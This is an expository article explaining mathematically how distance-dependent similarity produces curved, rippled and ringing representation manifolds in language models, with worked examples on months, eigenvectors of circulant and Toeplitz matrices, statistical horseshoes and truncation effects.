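# Why smooth similarity structure produces curved and rippled representation manifolds

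## Background on curves, ripples and similarity matrices

A representation manifold is the curve, loop or sheet that a neural network's internal vectors trace as some underlying quantity varies. Researchers have plotted many of these manifolds from language models (networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text), for quantities such as dates, historical years, ages and temperatures. The plots often show the same pattern, a curve that bends through several dimensions while each coordinate rises and falls like a wave as the quantity grows.

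This is odd, because a year is a single number, and a single direction in the network's space could hold it, with 1900 near one end, 1999 near the other, and the rest spaced evenly between them. The linear representation hypothesis suggests a layout like this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis as giving each concept one direction, with a coefficient that sets how far along it a vector reaches. At the other extreme, every year could have its own direction at right angles to all the rest. That takes a hundred dimensions for one century and loses the order, since every year is then equally far from every other. The curves fall between these extremes. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask why a model would spread a concept over more dimensions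 than its basic layout, a line or a loop, seems to need.

Not every ordered quantity forms a clean curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric size in three smaller models. They report clean one-dimensional curves where the current token (a word or fragment of one) alone determines the value, and messier arrangements where the model has to combine information from several places in the text.

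### The months as an example

The twelve calendar months are a small enough example to work through by hand. When a language model processes the word "April", it represents the word as a list of numbers called a representation vector. In the mid-sized model Qwen2.5-7B, this vector has 3,584 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually read the vector from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

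April also has a position in the calendar, month 4, that does not depend on any model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) call this position the latent coordinate in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. The coordinate wraps around for months, so December is one step from January, but it does not wrap around for historical years. As the coordinate runs through the year and back to January, the months' representation vectors trace a closed loop.

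Modell and colleagues formalize a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, and they assume a continuous, one-to-one map from those values to unit vectors. The vectors therefore keep the topology of the values, so an interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself and a circle becomes a closed loop. These assumptions do not determine the loop's shape, which may be flat or badly buckled.

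An experimenter, though, has only twelve points, one for each month. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) stress in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the line between such points comes from interpolation, so a point halfway between March and April need not represent "late March" in the model. Bhalla and colleagues concede that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### The similarity matrix

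One way to compare two vectors is to take their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is greater. The inner product also scales with the vectors' lengths. Dividing by both lengths removes this effect and gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

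The similarity matrix, or Gram matrix, is the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors. For the months, it has twelve rows and twelve columns, and the April row lists April's similarity to every month, including itself.

Suppose the months sit evenly around a flat circle of radius 1. Month number i then has the angle θ = 30° × i and the vector

v(i) = (cos θ, sin θ).

The inner product of two months is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for a month with itself, 0.87 for adjacent months, 0 for months three steps apart and −1 for months half a year apart. The function that maps a pair of latent coordinates to a similarity is called the kernel. Here the kernel has translation symmetry, which means it depends only on the gap between the coordinates. April and June are therefore exactly as similar as October and December.

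The matrix also fixes every distance. Writing G(i, j) for the similarity of months i and j,

squared distance = G(i, i) + G(j, j) − 2 G(i, j).

The squared distance between two points is the sum of their self-similarities minus twice their similarity to each other. For April and May, this is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.866, or about 0.27, so they are about 0.52 apart. For April and October, it is 4, so they are 2 apart, which is the diameter of the circle.

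The distances between all pairs of points determine the shape they form. The tutorial *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) shows that a similarity matrix likewise determines a set of vectors, except for rotation and reflection. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix X, their similarity matrix is XᵀX. Rotating or reflecting the whole set with a matrix Q changes the similarity matrix to (QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX, which is still XᵀX because QᵀQ is the identity. In one example, the tutorial uses train times between five Swiss cities as rough distances and recovers a recognisable map.

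Explaining why a similarity matrix has the entries it does also explains the shape of the curve, without referring to individual neurons. Two models of very different widths can have the same matrix, and if they do, they have the same curve. A matrix of cosines is the Gram matrix of the same vectors after rescaling each to length one, so it preserves their directions and discards their lengths.

### Principal components and centring

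We can recover the points from the matrix using its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the matrix, gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. For the months, each eigenvector has twelve entries, one per month. Scaling an eigenvector to length one and then multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the months' coordinates along one axis. The fourth entry is April's position on that axis.

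The similarity matrix of the flat circle has two eigenvalues of 6 and ten of zero. The eigenvectors for the two non-zero eigenvalues are a cosine wave and a sine wave over the year, and after scaling they are the two coordinates the example started from. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any other pair of perpendicular axes in that plane would work equally well. Months spaced evenly along a straight line, with the midpoint of the year at the origin, would give only one non-zero eigenvalue.

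Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same job after subtracting the average vector. It finds the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction is a principal component and gives every month one coordinate. The variance of that coordinate is the component's eigenvalue divided by the number of months, here 6/12 = 0.5 on each axis.

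The preparatory step is centring, which shifts all the points so that their average lies at the origin. This changes the inner products but not the distances. Month vectors have a good deal in common simply because they are month vectors, and without centring the leading component would tend to capture this shared part rather than the differences between months. Dokmanić and colleagues illustrate the effect with four points on a line that misses the origin. As vectors, these points span a plane, but they span only a line once their average is subtracted.

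Centring the similarity matrix means subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adding back the overall mean. Every row then sums to zero. Since each month's similarity to itself is positive, every row must also contain negative entries. A negative similarity between distant months is therefore unremarkable, which matters for the definition of ringing.

### Curved, rippled and ringing

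Discussions of these shapes easily run together three properties that a small extension of the example keeps apart. Give each month two more coordinates that cycle three times a year:

v(i) = (cos θ, sin θ, h cos 3θ, h sin 3θ).

The number h sets the strength of the extra cycle. For two months separated by an angle δ, the inner product becomes cos δ + h² cos 3δ. Dividing by 1 + h² gives these cosine similarities:

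| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle (h = 0) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Weak extra cycle (h = ½) | 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.69 | −1 |
| Strong extra cycle (h = 1) | 1 | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.43 | −1 |

*Curved* means only that the points do not lie on a straight line. All three loops are curved, and so is a plain arc.

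A *rippled* curve also bends through further dimensions, because faster waves add to the slowest one. A Fourier mode is a sine or cosine wave of one frequency along the latent coordinate, and the faster modes are called harmonics. The loops with h = ½ and h = 1 are rippled, but the flat circle is not.

*Ringing* is a pattern in the similarities: as distance grows, similarity falls, turns negative, and then rises again. Only the bottom row rings, with similarity rising from −0.25 at two months to 0.25 at four. In the middle row similarity falls all the way, so a curve can ripple even if its similarities don't ring. In a picture of the whole matrix, ringing appears as faint bands on either side of the diagonal. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) took the term from signal processing to describe the character-count curve found in Anthropic's model Claude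 3.5 Haiku.

Ripples are easy to miss in a plot of only the leading two components. For h = ½, the non-zero eigenvalues are 6, 6, 1.5 and 1.5, and such a plot shows a perfect circle but leaves out the two components with eigenvalue 1.5. Modell and colleagues raise this problem about earlier two-dimensional plots of weekdays and months.

A linear probe can mislead in a similar way. It is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, with weights fitted so that the sum predicts the latent coordinate. If one coordinate of a curve increases steadily while the others oscillate, the probe can use the steady one to make very accurate predictions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe does not show that the values lie along a line.

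### Intrinsic and extrinsic dimension

A rippled loop can have one dimension or four, depending on the definition of dimension. Neuroscientists encountered this ambiguity earlier, in recordings from large groups of neurons. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) clearly distinguishes the two meanings. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can label every point. It is one for any ring, because an angle identifies each point. The embedding dimension, which Gurnee and colleagues call extrinsic, is the number of directions the shape extends into. It is two for a flat ring and three or more for a warped one. Both differ from the ambient dimension, which is the number of entries in the vector.

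The three month loops all have intrinsic dimension one, but their extrinsic dimensions are two, four and four. Some concepts have a higher intrinsic dimension. For example, *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) concerns the positions of stars, which lie on a sphere and need two coordinates.

With real, noisy data, the extrinsic dimension depends on a cut-off. Researchers usually count how many principal components it takes to reach some share of the variance, and Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common choice. The leading two components of the loop with h = ½ carry exactly 80% of the variance, so the loop counts as two-dimensional at that cut-off but four-dimensional at 95%. Any figure for the number of dimensions a curve occupies should therefore include the threshold used.

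### Kinds of evidence

An explanation of the curves has to cover why the extrinsic dimension exceeds the intrinsic one and why the extra coordinates look like waves. Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and they support different conclusions.

A derivation starts from an assumption about the similarity matrix, such as translation symmetry, and proves what curve must result. It can establish that the assumption is sufficient to produce ripples, but not whether real text or real networks satisfy it. Measurements on a corpus, a large body of text, can help answer the question for text. Karkada and colleagues, for instance, trace similarity to co-occurrence, which can be measured by counting how often two words appear near each other. These counts alone cannot show that a network learns the pattern.

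Researchers can test what causes a shape with a controlled experiment, in which they change the data or the training, hold the rest fixed and compare the resulting shapes. For example, they can delete the statistics that link months to one another and check whether the months still form a loop. Observing a finished model shows which shapes occur in systems people use, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because quite different causes can produce the same curve.

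None of this shows whether a model *uses* the curve. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers overwrite part of a vector in the middle of a computation and record how the output changes. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) explores the possibility that a curve is present while a given computation relies on a single straight direction. Interventions also have a weakness, which follows from Gupta and colleagues' point about interpolation. An edited vector can land in a region that no ordinary text would produce, and the model's response there may reveal little about how it normally works.

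## Why a similarity that depends only on distance yields sine waves

Under translation symmetry, the kernel is a function C(Δ) of the gap Δ alone. This is enough to rule out a straight line, regardless of the network's size, its training or the meaning of the values. For evenly spaced values on a circle, it also makes every coordinate of the curve an exact sine wave. On an open line, such as a run of years, the coordinates are still waves, but the two ends alter their frequencies.

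### Why the curve is not a long straight line

Under translation symmetry every value has the same similarity to itself, C(0). The distance formula from the months example then simplifies to

squared distance = 2(C(0) − C(Δ)).

On a straight line, squared distance grows as Δ², so values ten steps apart have a hundred times the squared distance of neighbours. In the formula above, squared distance never exceeds 4C(0), because a cosine never drops below −1 and so C(Δ) never drops below −C(0). If similarity fades to zero for distant values, the squared distance levels off at 2C(0). For example, if similarity between years faded to zero within twenty years, 1900 would be as far from 1960 as from 1999.

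A geometric argument also shows that three or more distinct vectors can't lie on a straight line, whatever the kernel. A vector's squared length is its similarity to itself, which is the same for every vector because similarity depends only on distance. The tips of the vectors therefore lie on a sphere around the origin, and a straight line crosses a sphere at two points at most.

The symmetry must hold for similarities, not just distances. The distance between two evenly spaced points on a line depends only on how many steps apart they are, but their inner product also depends on where they are. For points at 1, 2 and 3 on a line through the origin, the inner products of neighbours are 2 and 6.

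A short stretch of the curve can still look straight. Take the bell-shaped kernel C(Δ) = exp(−Δ²/2w²), where w is its width, and compare the curve with a line that has the same spacing at very small gaps:

| Gap, in kernel widths | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance along the curve's chord | 0.088 | 0.79 | 1.73 | 1.98 |
| Squared distance on the line | 0.09 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Values form an almost straight arc if they span less than a third of a kernel width, but not if they span three widths. This requires a kernel with a smooth, rounded top. An exponential kernel, exp(−|Δ|/σ), has a sharp peak at zero, so doubling a small gap between values doubles the squared distance between their representations. On a straight line, the squared distance would quadruple, so even very short stretches of the curve are not close to straight.

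### Values on a circle

Suppose N values are spaced evenly around a circle, as the months are, and numbered in order from 0 to N − 1. If similarity depends only on distance, each row of the similarity matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Gray calls a matrix with this pattern circulant in *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices*, a review for engineers.

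Let S be the operation that moves every entry of a list one place around the circle. Since the rows of the matrix G all hold the same entries in the same cyclic order, multiplying by G and then shifting gives the same list as shifting and then multiplying. Now suppose that v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ. Then

G(Sv) = S(Gv) = λ(Sv),

so the shifted list is an eigenvector too, with the same eigenvalue. Sine waves fit this requirement well, because shifting a cosine by an angle α only mixes it with the sine of the same frequency:

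cos(θ − α) = cos α cos θ + sin α sin θ.

A sine and a cosine of one frequency can therefore share an eigenvalue, and no shift takes them outside the plane that they span.

To prove that the waves really are eigenvectors, Karkada and colleagues follow the standard route of multiplying one by the matrix. The algebra is shortest with a complex wave, v(q) = exp(2πi·mq/N), which combines a cosine and a sine that each make m cycles around the circle. Entry p of the product is

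Σ C(q − p) v(q) = Σ C(r) v(p + r) = v(p) × Σ C(r) v(r).

The first two sums run over q and r respectively. The first step substitutes p + r for q, which works because a circle has no ends and r still covers every gap once. The second step uses the rule that exponentials turn addition into multiplication, so v(p + r) = v(p) v(r). The last sum does not contain p at all. Multiplying by G has returned the same wave, scaled by a constant, and that constant is the eigenvalue:

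λ(m) = Σ C(r) cos(2πmr/N).

The sine terms cancel because C(r) = C(−r). These sums are the kernel's Fourier coefficients, which give the amount of each wave in C. There are N such waves, all orthogonal to one another, so they form a complete set of eigenvectors of G.

Scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, as before, gives the coordinates of value p:

√(2λ(m)/N) × cos(2πmp/N) and √(2λ(m)/N) × sin(2πmp/N), for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

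Each frequency m thus has its own plane, in which the values go around a circle m times. The curve in the full space combines all these circles. Centring removes the constant wave, m = 0, on which every value has the same coordinate. If N is even, the fastest wave alternates between +1 and −1 and has no sine partner, so it contributes a single coordinate.

### An example with eight points

Take eight points on a circle, each with similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to the other five. Only three terms of the sum survive, and the eigenvalues are

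λ(m) = 1 + cos(πm/4).

| Cycles around the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2 | 1.707 (twice) | 1 (twice) | 0.293 (twice) | 0 |
| Radius of the circle in that plane | – | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.27 | – |
| Share of variance after centring | – | 57% | 33% | 10% | 0% |

The eigenvalues add up to 8, the sum of the eight self-similarities. The eigenvalue for a cosine that makes one cycle is easy to check by hand. The cosine has the values 1, 0.707, 0, −0.707, −1 and so on. At the starting point, multiplying by the matrix gives 1 + 0.5 × (0.707 + 0.707) = 1.707. At the next point it gives 0.707 + 0.5 × (1 + 0) = 1.207, which is again 1.707 times the original entry.

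The distances confirm that the points do not follow a line. Neighbours are 1 apart, and all other pairs are √2 (about 1.41) apart. On a line, the distance would be 2 for points two steps apart and 3 for points three steps apart.

The zero in the last column is the smallest eigenvalue a matrix of inner products can have, because each eigenvalue is a sum of squared coordinates. If neighbours had similarity 0.6 and the rest stayed at 0, the alternating wave would have eigenvalue 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and no set of vectors could produce that matrix. Some functions of distance therefore cannot be kernels.

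### Values on an open line

For an open scale such as historical years, the matrix still has constant diagonals (it is Toeplitz), but its rows don't wrap around. Shifting a list pushes a value off the end of the scale, so the argument for the circle fails at that step.

Cutting the circle of eight between two neighbours removes their similarity of 0.5 to each other and leaves everything else the same. Before centring, the eigenvectors are sine waves that would reach zero one step beyond each end, and the eigenvalues are 1 + cos(20°n) for n = 1 to 8, starting with 1.94, 1.77, 1.50 and 1.17. The eigenvalues no longer come in equal pairs, because a wave shifted along the line would no longer reach zero at those two points. Centring mostly removes the slowest wave, a single hump with the same sign everywhere. The leading principal component is then the wave that runs from positive values on one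 side to negative values on the other, with eigenvalue 1.77, and the next has an eigenvalue of about 1.54.

The importance of the ends depends on how far the kernel reaches. Gray shows that Toeplitz matrices and suitably matched circulant ones become equivalent, in an averaged sense, as the number of values grows while the kernel stays fixed. The main result is Szegő's theorem, by which, under technical conditions, the average of any continuous function of the eigenvalues approaches the average of the same function over the kernel's Fourier transform. This describes the eigenvalues collectively when the scale is long enough that each value resembles only a small fraction of the others. It reveals little about the few leading eigenvectors in a plot, and the ends still matter when the kernel covers a good part of the range.

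Karkada and colleagues solve a case of the second kind exactly. Their latent coordinate x runs from −1 to 1, the kernel is exp(−|Δ|/σ), and the values are packed so densely that sums become integrals. They also assume that the vectors have enough dimensions to hold every wave. An eigenvector is now a function f(x) that satisfies

∫ C(x − y) f(y) dy = λ f(x).

The exponential has a convenient property. Away from the peak, its second derivative is the kernel itself divided by σ². The combination C − σ²C″ is therefore zero everywhere except at a gap of zero, where the sharp peak produces an infinitely narrow spike of total weight 2σ. Applying the same combination to both sides of the equation turns the integral on the left into 2σf(x), and what remains is

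f″ = −k²f, with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²).

This is the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, and its solutions are sines and cosines. The wavenumber k sets how fast they oscillate.

The ends decide which wavenumbers can occur. At x = 1 every other value lies to the left, and differentiating the integral there shows that the slope of f must equal −f(1)/σ. A mirror-image condition holds at x = −1. For sine waves these conditions become tan k = −σk. Centring leaves the sines alone, because they already average zero, but it subtracts a constant from each cosine and changes the cosine condition to tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). Sines and cosines alternate in the resulting list of components. For σ = 1 it begins:

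| Principal component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | sine | cosine | sine | cosine |
| Wavenumber k | 2.03 | 3.29 | 4.91 | 6.36 |
| Cycles across the range | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.56 | 2.02 |
| Squared amplitude | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Share of variance | 45% | 20% | 9% | 6% |

The frequencies are close to ½, 1, 1½ and 2 cycles but do not equal them. A decomposition in *On the Approximation of the Discrete Karhunen-Loève Transform for Stationary Processes* (Unser, 1984) helps explain this pattern. It splits a symmetric Toeplitz matrix into a circulant part and a skew-circulant part, in which entries change sign when they wrap around. Waves with a whole number of cycles diagonalize the circulant part, and waves with an extra half cycle diagonalize the skew-circulant part. The matrix for an open line is the sum of both parts, so its eigenvectors are a compromise between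 the two sets of waves.

### Why slow waves come first

Translation symmetry implies that the coordinates are waves, but it doesn't determine their order. In the months example with an extra cycle of strength h, the symmetry holds for every h, but if h exceeds 1, the wave that cycles three times a year has the larger eigenvalue. In a plot of the leading two components, the months would then go around a circle three times, with January, May and September at the same point.

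Slower waves usually have larger eigenvalues because similarity falls gradually with distance. Each eigenvalue is a sum of the kernel multiplied by a cosine. A slow cosine stays close to 1 wherever the kernel is large, so the products add up, while a fast cosine changes sign several times in that region and most of the products cancel. For the exponential kernel, the eigenvalue 2σ/(1 + σ²k²) always decreases as the frequency k increases.

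Other kernels give a weaker guarantee. On a circle, any similarity that never rises with distance puts the slowest pair first, apart from ties. Such a kernel is a sum of flat windows of different widths, plus a constant that centring removes. Over each window, the slowest cosine adds up to at least as much as any faster one. The rest of the order can be irregular. For example, if the similarity between months falls in equal steps, from 1 for a month with itself to 0 for months half a year apart, the eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles a year are 2.49, 0 and 0.33, so the second harmonic is missing and the third takes its place. The rate at which the later eigenvalues shrink depends on the kernel's smoothness.

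The order of the waves explains the shapes in published plots. For a cyclic concept, the first two components are the cosine and sine of the slowest wave, so the points form a circle. A third component adds a wave with two cycles, which bends the circle up and down twice to make a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find this shape for the twelve months and call the plots "Calendar Pringles". For an open line, the first two components form an arch or horseshoe, and a third adds the first visible ripple.

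Any pair of components traces a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions are sine waves, each with its own frequency. On a circle, the frequencies are whole numbers, so the path closes. Plotting cos θ against sin 2θ gives a figure of eight, and plotting sin θ against cos 2θ gives an arch that the points cover twice. Both are two-dimensional views of the same higher-dimensional curve. The sine and cosine of each frequency have equal eigenvalues, so PCA may return any rotation of the pair, and small irregularities in the data determine which view appears. On the open line, no two components have equal eigenvalues, so the phases are fixed, and the frequencies generally give a path with two separate ends.

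This prediction is a stricter test than a circle or an arch, which many mechanisms could produce. Karkada and colleagues checked it on word embedding models, which learn one fixed vector for each word based on the words that appear near it. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the vectors for historical years trace the predicted open Lissajous curves. To test a finer cycle, they also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The vectors for the 365 dates follow closed curves with the frequencies the theory predicts for a circle.

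Linear probes also do well on curves because the leading components are slow waves. In the exponential example, the leading component, sin(2.03x), carries only 45% of the variance of the vectors, yet a straight-line fit to that component alone explains 95% of the variance in x. Adding the third component raises the figure to 99%. This is consistent with the R² of 0.985 that Gurnee and colleagues obtained with a linear probe for the character count. Karkada and colleagues prove a related bound for values on a circle. If the eigenvalues fall as frequency rises, the squared error of the best linear probe shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/r, where r is the number of leading components it can use.

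### Horseshoes and cosine transforms

Statisticians knew of these curves long before anyone looked for them in neural networks. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) traces the discovery of the horseshoe to David Kendall's 1970 work on seriation, the problem of putting archaeological finds in order. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Ecologists see it when they compare the species at different sites. In one survey of Belgium, the sites formed a horseshoe that closely followed altitude. Many of these plots use multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of dissimilarities into a map, as in the Swiss train example.

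Diaconis and colleagues measured how often each pair of US House members disagreed over 669 votes in 2005. They included 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of the roll calls. A three-dimensional map of these disagreement rates showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

Their model places legislators along a left-to-right interval. Each bill cuts the interval at a random point, and legislators on opposite sides of the cut vote differently. The chance that two legislators disagree is then the distance between them, d. The scaling method uses 1 − exp(−d) in place of a squared distance. By the formula 2(C(0) − C(Δ)), this amounts to assuming that similarity decays exponentially with distance. The resulting equations for the waves match those Karkada and colleagues derived for words eighteen years later, with σ = 2 and both sets written in the same coordinate.

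The model also explains the second horseshoe. If members of different parties are all equally dissimilar, the leading component separates the parties, and each party has its own slow sine wave, with the same eigenvalue for both. In the voting data, the leading eigenvalue was 0.132 and the next two were 0.0076 and 0.0063, close to the equal pair the model predicts. This is only rough support for the model, since real legislators are not evenly spaced and real bills do not cut the interval uniformly.

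Diaconis and colleagues suggest a more general reason why horseshoes are so common. They cite a follow-up by Jan de Leeuw and a property of the matrix called total positivity, which they take to imply that one leading eigenvector rises steadily and the other has a single peak. Plotting the two against each other gives an arch. In the exact solution, the leading wave does not quite rise steadily. It is sin(3.67(x − ½)) on the interval from 0 to 1, which peaks at about x = 0.93 and then drops by 3 or 4% by the end. This reversal turns the tips of the arch inward. For σ = 1 in the earlier example, the drop is larger, about 10%. Diaconis and colleagues also note that, contrary to some accounts, the second coordinate is not a quadratic function of the first.

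Signal engineers arrived at the same waves while trying to compress signals in which neighbouring samples resemble each other. PCA, which they call the Karhunen-Loève transform, is the best tool for this by several measures, but it is slow because it requires computing new components for each kind of signal. The discrete cosine transform, which Ahmed conceived in 1972, instead uses a fixed set of cosines with ½, 1, 1½ and more cycles across the block of samples.

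A common model for such signals is the first-order Markov process, in which each sample is the previous one times a correlation ρ, plus fresh noise. The covariance of two samples is then proportional to ρ to the power of the gap between them. This is the exponential kernel on an open line, where a large σ corresponds to a ρ close to 1. Shanmugam (1975), in *Comments on "Discrete Cosine Transform"*, argued that the cosine transform and PCA become equivalent for long signals if the covariance matrix is Toeplitz. Wang and Mukherjee credit Flickner and Ahmed with a rigorous proof in 1982 that PCA of a Markov process becomes the cosine transform as ρ approaches 1.

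The open-line solution has the same limit. As σ grows, the conditions at the ends push the wavenumbers towards π/2, π, 3π/2 and so on, the half-cycle steps of the cosine transform. The reason is easier to see in the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has the same eigenvectors. For a Markov process, the inverse links each sample only to itself and its two neighbours. NPTEL's *Module 4.3*, a set of course notes, points out that the cosines are exact eigenvectors of a matrix very close to this inverse. With suitable scaling, the two matrices differ only in two corner entries, one for each end of the signal, and the difference vanishes as ρ approaches 1.

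### Inexact symmetry and uneven spacing

Real data never satisfy these assumptions exactly, but some departures leave the sine waves unchanged. Adding the same constant to every similarity has no effect after centring. Adding a constant only to the diagonal, so that each value resembles itself more than the kernel predicts, raises every eigenvalue equally before centring without changing the waves or their order. Karkada and colleagues rely on this second fact because their counts for months fit a smooth kernel well everywhere except on the diagonal.

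Suppose similarity still depends only on the latent gap, but the sample has many values from one part of the scale and few from another. The distance between any two values stays the same, so the points still lie on the same bent curve, and only their density along it changes. However, the crowded part of the curve now has more influence on the principal components, so the coordinates along the new axes are no longer exact sine waves. The equal pairs on a circle and the precise Lissajous figures are also lost.

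The slow waves change less than the fast ones in such cases. Diaconis and colleagues prove a bound that explains why. An error of size ε in the matrix moves an eigenvector by at most about ε/(s − ε), where s is the distance from its eigenvalue to the nearest different one. In the exponential example with σ = 1, an error of 0.02 can shift the leading component by at most about 10% and the second by about 29%. The third and fourth eigenvalues are so close together that the bound gives no useful limit, and their waves can mix freely. For a pair of equal eigenvalues on a circle, the bound limits how far the plane spanned by their eigenvectors can move, but not how far the individual axes can turn within it.

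Karkada and colleagues tested an uneven case with the 48 contiguous US states, whose positions need two latent coordinates. They built a similarity matrix from the distances between the states' centres and computed its eigenvectors numerically, since no formula applies. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, though they were not exact waves. Word embeddings, text embedding models and a language model all showed similar patterns. The comparison is qualitative, and it supports the order of the eigenvectors more than their exact form.

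The derivation also assumes that the kernel stays the same along the scale, which may not hold. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to wider ranges of counts as the counts grow, so a gap of five characters reduces similarity less late in a line than early in it. If relabelling the scale, for example by taking logarithms, makes the kernel uniform, the derivation applies in the new coordinate. The waves would then stretch out at higher counts when plotted against the original count. If no relabelling works, translation symmetry no longer predicts the waves, though equal vector lengths would still rule out a straight line.

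## Why fitting many values into few dimensions produces ringing

Each wave in the previous section takes up one dimension, and a finely detailed curve may need dozens of waves. A language model stores many other things in the same vector, so it may have only a few dimensions for any one quantity. If it keeps only the slowest waves, the curve fits in those dimensions, but the similarities change. Some that should be zero become negative and others become positive, which produces ringing.

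### Capacity and resolution

Gurnee and colleagues explain the character-count curve as a compromise between capacity (roughly the number of dimensions available) and resolution (how far apart neighbouring counts lie). The counts run from 1 to 150, and the model has to tell neighbours apart because a single character can decide whether the next word fits on the line.

Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues add that this layout works poorly when estimates are noisy. For example, a vector halfway between the directions for 41 and 43 has no component along the direction for 42.

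Putting all the counts along a single direction uses the fewest dimensions. But each step must be larger than the noise, so the vectors for high counts become far longer than those for low counts. This is a problem for transformers, which repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length. Rescaling keeps only a vector's direction, and the directions from the origin to points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees. With 150 counts, neighboring counts would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

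A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. The table shows how long the vectors must be for neighbouring values to lie one unit apart. The two curves are closed loops to keep the calculation simple.

| Layout of 150 values | Dimensions | Vector length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line centred on the origin | 1 | up to 74.5 |
| Flat circle | 2 | 23.9 |
| Loop with equal waves of one, two and three cycles | 6 | 11.1 |
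| One direction per value | 150 | 0.7 |

The six-dimensional loop needs vectors less than half as long as the flat circle does. In one of its three planes the values go around three times, so each step in that plane is three times as long as it would be if they went around once at the same radius. The number of characters left in a line covers a smaller range, and Gurnee and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the model stores it in a smaller subspace.

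### The best approximation in fewer dimensions

Vectors in k dimensions have a similarity matrix with at most k non-zero eigenvalues, so an ideal similarity matrix that needs more dimensions can only be approximated. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the approximation with the smallest sum of squared differences over all entries keeps the k largest eigenvalues with their eigenvectors and sets the other eigenvalues to zero. The result is itself a similarity matrix, and its vectors are the original ones projected onto the k leading eigenvectors. For values on a circle, this means keeping the strongest waves.

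The eight-point circle from the previous section shows the effect. Its five largest eigenvalues belong to the constant wave and to the pairs with one and two cycles. Keeping these five gives, for points r steps apart,

C(r) = [2 + 3.41 cos(45° × r) + 2 cos(90° × r)] / 8.

Keeping only three removes the last term.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
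| Five waves kept | 0.927 | 0.552 | 0 | −0.052 | 0.073 |
| Three waves kept | 0.677 | 0.552 | 0.25 | −0.052 | −0.177 |

With five waves, similarity falls to zero, turns negative and then rises to 0.073 on the far side of the circle. This is exactly the effect of discarding the fast pair, which contributed 0.073 × cos(135° × r) at a distance of r steps, or 0.052 at three steps and −0.073 at four. The target is zero at those distances only because the slow and fast waves cancel, so removing the fast pair leaves the oscillating sum of the slow waves.

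Three waves produce no ringing because they form a flat circle raised off the origin, and similarity on that circle keeps falling until the opposite point. Ringing therefore occurs only when there are at least two frequencies but too few to reproduce the target.

Truncation also costs resolution. The distance between neighbours is 1 in the full set, 0.87 with five waves and 0.5 with three.

Gurnee and colleagues compare ringing to the Gibbs phenomenon. When a limited number of sine waves approximate a signal with a sudden jump, their sum overshoots the jump by about 9% of its height. Adding waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't reduce its height. The eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, by contrast, are never negative, so the error at any distance is at most the self-similarity that truncation removes, which is 1 − 0.927 = 0.073 in the example. Adding dimensions shrinks this bound,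 so enough of them will always remove ringing caused by truncation.

### From 150 dimensions to five

Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to a circle of unit vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to those further away. After they projected the set onto its top five eigenvectors, the similarity matrix showed ringing, and the loop rippled when plotted in three dimensions. They describe the original circle as highly curved, and the projection as keeping as much of that curvature as five dimensions allow.

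The size of the rings is easy to estimate when the target has a very narrow peak, because the slowest waves then have almost equal eigenvalues. The five-dimensional cosine similarity of two values separated by an angle δ is then close to

(1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5.

| Angle apart | 0° | 72° | 104° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps apart, out of 150 | 0 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

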